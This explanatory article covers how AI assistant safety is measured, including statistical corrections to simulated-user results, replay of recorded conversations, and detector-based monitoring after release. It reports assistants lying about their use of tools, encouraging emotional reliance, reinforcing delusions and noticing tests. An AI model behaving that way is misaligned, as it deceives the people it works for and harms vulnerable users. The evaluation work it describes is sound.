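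Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used a judge model to look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973. This is encouraging, since Petri's users are simulated and WildChat's are real. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or going along with requests too easily. If so, a ranking could put two models in the right order overall but in the wrong order for the rare harm that a developer is worried about.

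Results for single kinds of harm are less reassuring. Across three successive updates of ChatGPT's model, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as many as expected by chance, while new replies to ordinary users' conversations predicted it in 12.

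## How human data can correct simulated results

Suppose an airline's assistant completes 72% of 5,000 customer-service tasks with simulated customers. The figure is probably too high, because simulated customers tend to be more helpful than real ones, but the airline can afford to test only 200 tasks with people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions so that errors in the predictions don't bias the result. Here, the tests with people provide the measurements and the simulations provide the predictions.

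### Adding the average human difference

The airline picks another 200 tasks at random from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a simulated customer and once with a person. Let f be 1 if the assistant succeeds with the simulated customer and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for the person. With N tasks that only simulated customers attempt and n tasks that both attempt,

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

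The corrected success rate is the simulated average across all tasks plus the average difference, human result minus simulated result, on the tasks run with both. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 72% of all tasks with simulated customers. On the 200 tasks also run with people, it succeeds on 73% with simulated customers and 61% with people. The difference is −12 points, so the corrected rate is 72 − 12 = 60%. A terrible simulator wouldn't bias this estimate. If simulated customers succeeded at everything, the simulated average would be 100%, the difference would be −39 points, and the estimate would be 61%, the same as the result from people alone.

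A bad simulator can make the estimate less precise, though. The variance is

σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N,

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that. For people alone, the variance is σ²(Y)/n. Running more simulated tasks shrinks only the second term. The correction therefore helps only if simulated customers mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks as people do, so that Y − f varies less than Y.

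A tuned version multiplies every f by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, so that a weak simulator counts for less. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data and is essentially never worse than using people alone. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. For the airline, the margins of error in percentage points would be:

| Tasks on which the simulated customer and the person get different results | People alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
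|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±6.8 | ±6.1 | ±5.6 |
| 30% | ±6.8 | ±7.5 | ±6.4 |

These gains are small for 5,000 simulated conversations. If ρ is the correlation between the simulated result f and the human result Y, even unlimited simulation reduces the number of people needed for a given precision by only a fraction ρ². In *SimulatorArena*, simulated and human ratings of single conversations had correlations of 0.27 to 0.36, which would reduce the number of people needed by roughly 7% to 13%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the size of such a study, which become the standard formulas when the predictions carry no information.

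*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of about that size from research on moral dilemmas. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. The gain was small partly because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how well any simulator can predict them. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure a simulator's bias still need the simulator.

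Whether simulated conversations are worth adding depends partly on their price. In the 20% case, the tuned correction gives the airline's 200 human conversations the precision of about 290. If a simulated conversation costs 3% as much as a human one, the upper limit in *SimulatorArena*, the airline's 5,200 simulated conversations cost as much as testing another 156 people. The airline would have gotten more precision for the same money by testing 356 people and simulating nothing. Cutting the simulated-only tasks to 1,000 would have made simulation worthwhile, giving the precision of about 276 people for the price of 236.

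The corrected rate is an average, so it can hide errors that go in opposite directions. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers succeeded 4.8 percentage points more often on average than people in the United States. Subtracting 4.8 points everywhere would give a success rate below zero on the hardest tasks, where simulated customers always failed and people succeeded 30.8% of the time. A developer who wants correct rates for hard tasks, or for older customers, needs a human sample for each.

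The correction also applies only to the assistant in the test, because the simulator gap can differ between assistants. A developer therefore can't subtract the same 12 points from the next version's score. Zhou and colleagues collected the right kind of paired data, but only for one assistant. If the participants are paid volunteers, the corrected success rate is also specific to paid volunteers and may differ from the rate with real users.

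These problems are manageable for common outcomes, but the method fails for rare harm. In the earlier invented example, the assistant harmed 2.1 real users per 10,000 conversations, and the simulated rate was 0.3. If 1,000 people then talk to that assistant, there is an 81% chance that it harms none of them. The correction is then almost always zero, and the estimate stays at 0.3, a seventh of the true rate. If the assistant harms one person, the correction adds 10 per 10,000 and the estimate rises to 10.3, about five times the true rate. These errors would average out over many such trials, but the developer runs only one.

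The developer would need about 14,300 human conversations (3 divided by 0.00021) to expect even three harms. If three occurred, the 95% interval for the rate of harm would still run from about 0.4 to 6 per 10,000 conversations. By comparison, the Oxford medical trial, which was large for this field, collected 1,800 answers from people using an assistant.

The usual formula for the margin of error is also unreliable with so few cases. If nobody in the paired sample comes to harm, the formula gives a margin close to zero, which overstates how precisely the developer knows the rate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) finds that standard intervals for a simple proportion can contain the true rate less often than they should. So-called exact intervals avoid this problem but are wider.

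### Replaying real conversations

Recorded conversations provide much more data on human behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a method called replay for their ChatGPT forecasts. In replay, a new assistant writes the next reply in a conversation that someone had with an older one. For example, if a man told last year's assistant that he was giving away his furniture, the developer can find out how this year's assistant would answer him, and he never sees the new answer.

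Replay corrects the two main errors in a simulated harm rate because the messages have real wording and frequencies, and assistants seldom mistake them for a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Replay also provides enough conversations to count fairly rare harms. At a rate of 2.1 harms per 10,000 conversations, a replay of 300,000 would contain about 63, provided that the harm appears in the one new reply.

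OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error across several models at a factor of 1.5. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
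|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or similar beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecasts for tool use and violent wrongdoing were very accurate, and a developer who had assumed no change would have missed both shifts. But in the last three rows, which matter most for users in distress, the previous model's rate was closer than the forecast to the actual rate, though only slightly in the last two. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose to two and a half times its previous rate, and replay did not predict this increase.

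One possible reason, apart from flaws in the test software, is that the recorded user was responding to the old assistant. If a new assistant is warmer, users may confide in it more as the conversation goes on, and their later messages, which no recording contains, may invite more warmth.

This limit also makes replay a poor measure of many common outcomes. Whether a customer gets the right booking depends on what the customer says next, and the next recorded message was written in response to a different reply from the one being tested. A developer can have a simulated user continue the conversation from that point, but then the result again depends on the simulator.

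OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the paper's appendix, the team first registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It improved the software after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final analysis uses the April forecasts, with corrections to some of the comparison figures. The team didn't finish the forecasts until after the release, but it couldn't have fitted them to outcomes it hadn't seen.

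Recordings can also go out of date. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from product updates. Williams and colleagues suggest that using the most recent conversations would reduce the error. Even recent conversations can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet, and a company launching its first assistant has no recordings of its own.

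Assistants that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they relied on may have changed. Running an unreleased assistant on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model picked the replayed session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Both versions shared a real history up to the last turn, which made them harder to tell apart than a real session and a wholly invented audit.

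Privacy limits who can use replay and whose conversations it covers. OpenAI replayed conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. People may be less willing to share a conversation about suicide than one about a spreadsheet. If so, the recordings would underrepresent the users whose conversations a safety team most needs.

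Outside testers have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose users agreed to have their conversations published. In the replay study by Sheahan and Carroll, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

### Checking the harm that simulation finds

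Where no suitable recordings exist, testers still depend on simulated users to find failures. People can then check those failures one by one, which takes far fewer people than measuring a failure rate. Hullman and colleagues discuss this approach, called simulate-then-validate, in social science, where researchers use simulated participants to choose which experiments to run with people. They also cite a comparison with 156 published experiments that gives a good reason not to skip validation. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people.

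Testers first need to know whether a real person could have written the simulated user's messages. Clinicians can judge this for a simulated suicidal user, and they need to read only the messages that led to the failure. Checking ordinary requests is cheap. Jeong and colleagues paid 30 people a total of £162 to rate 200 simulated requests for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information, with six people rating each request. The average human ratings agreed closely with an automated judge's on brevity (a correlation of 0.80) but less well on informality (0.44). Automated checks of whether a message sounds like a person may therefore need more human supervision for some features than for others.

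The next check is whether the harm recurs when people put the message in their own words. For the earlier example of the man giving away his belongings, a tester could describe his situation to 20 people, have each write the message, and run the assistant several times on each version. If the assistant misses the danger in 15 of the 20 versions, the failure doesn't depend on the simulator's phrasing. If it misses the danger in only one, the failure is still real but much narrower. Testing one wording isn't enough, because in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, two people who described the same dangerous headache in similar words received opposite advice.

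This check exposes nobody to the assistant, because the writers don't have to see its replies. The check's weakness is that people who aren't suicidal may write what they imagine a suicidal person would write, and a language model may produce much the same thing.

Checking only the failures that simulation finds removes false alarms but can't reveal what the simulation or the judge model missed. Suppose a judge model flags 100 of 10,000 conversations. Human reviewers confirm that 60 of these are harmful, but the 9,900 unflagged conversations include another 20 harmful ones. The reviewers could read a random 1% of the unflagged conversations and count each harmful one they find as 100. On average this gives the correct total of 80. But 82% of the time they will find none and estimate 60, and if they find one they will estimate 160.

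Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this problem in data on credit-card fraud, where 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. They compared several ways of estimating the fraud rate after checking about 2.5% of the transactions. When they chose the transactions at random, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time. When they used a model's predictions to choose, the intervals contained it between 63% and 82% of the time, depending on the method.

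The researchers suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the intervals worse. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the guided methods seldom picked them. A sample without these frauds gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. A safety team faces the same risk if a model chooses which transcripts people read. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. This is a sensible way to find failures, but estimating the failure rate also requires a random sample.

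### Counting harm after release

After release, developers can measure the rate of harm among real users, but each case they count means that someone received a harmful reply. In the running example, estimating the rate to within about a third requires about 35 cases, which would take about 167,000 conversations. Developers can release the assistant to a small group first and stop if harm appears, but a small release is less likely to reveal rare harm.

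The count depends on the detector, usually a language model that reads conversations and flags the harmful ones. If the real harm rate is p, the detector catches a share s of harmful conversations, and it wrongly flags a share e of harmless ones, then it will flag a share

m = s·p + e(1 − p)

of all conversations. Suppose p is 2.1 per 10,000, s is 60% and e is 1 per 10,000. The detector flags about 2.3 per 10,000. That looks almost exactly right, although it has missed 40% of the harm and nearly half of its flags are wrong. If a new version of the assistant then halves the real rate, the flagged rate falls by only 28%, because the false alarms stay the same.

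Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. To find out how much harm the detector misses, they also have to read conversations it didn't flag, which are nearly all harmless. The formula for correcting simulated results works here too, with the detector's label as f and the reviewer's as Y. Hullman and colleagues expect predictions to help more in labelling text than in predicting behaviour, so the gains may be larger than with simulated people. But for harm this rare, the reviewers still need a very large sample.

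A faulty grader can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Williams and colleagues used the same model as the grader before and after release, so their results show how well replay predicts what that grader will find. If the grader can't detect a subtle way of encouraging a delusion, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will leave it out, and the two may agree perfectly.

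Monitoring shows how people react to the new assistant, which replay can't do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. This should work well when users notice that something is wrong. It will probably work less well for delusions, because Huang found that users seldom object when an assistant wrongly endorses what they believe.

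### When people can't take part

None of these methods lets a developer try an unreleased assistant on people in crisis. Developers run safety tests to find out whether the assistant might encourage someone to kill themselves, and recruiting suicidal people for those tests would expose them to that danger. This is the strongest argument for simulated users, because without them the first long conversations between a new assistant and someone in crisis would happen after release, often unmonitored.

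Having volunteers role-play users is a reasonable compromise for some tests. The Oxford researchers, who did this to test medical advice, recommend systematic testing with human users before any public release in healthcare. Role play would be harder to use for psychosis, because a volunteer who acts out a delusion doesn't believe it and isn't at risk of believing it more strongly after talking to the assistant.

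Replaying recorded messages can test a new assistant on the words of people who really were in crisis, without exposing those people to it. But they wrote the messages to get help, not to provide test data. A company that replays the messages takes on a duty to protect the people who wrote them, even if they agreed to a general data policy.

Simulation is therefore hardest to check where testers have the most reason to use it. Some researchers validate simulated people in one setting and then rely on them in another where human data are hard to get, but Hullman and colleagues argue that this gives no statistical guarantee. In the comparison with 156 published experiments, the share of main effects that language models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Similarly, simulated users that closely match people booking flights may not match users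 who are suicidal or manic.

A company with recordings of real users' conversations can test part of its simulation without recruiting anyone. The realsim framework by Liu and colleagues accepts other collections of conversations in place of the public ones, so a safety team could use it to check whether its simulated users disclose distress as late, or as indirectly, as real users do. But the recordings would come only from people who had chosen to talk to an assistant, and that assistant would be an older one.
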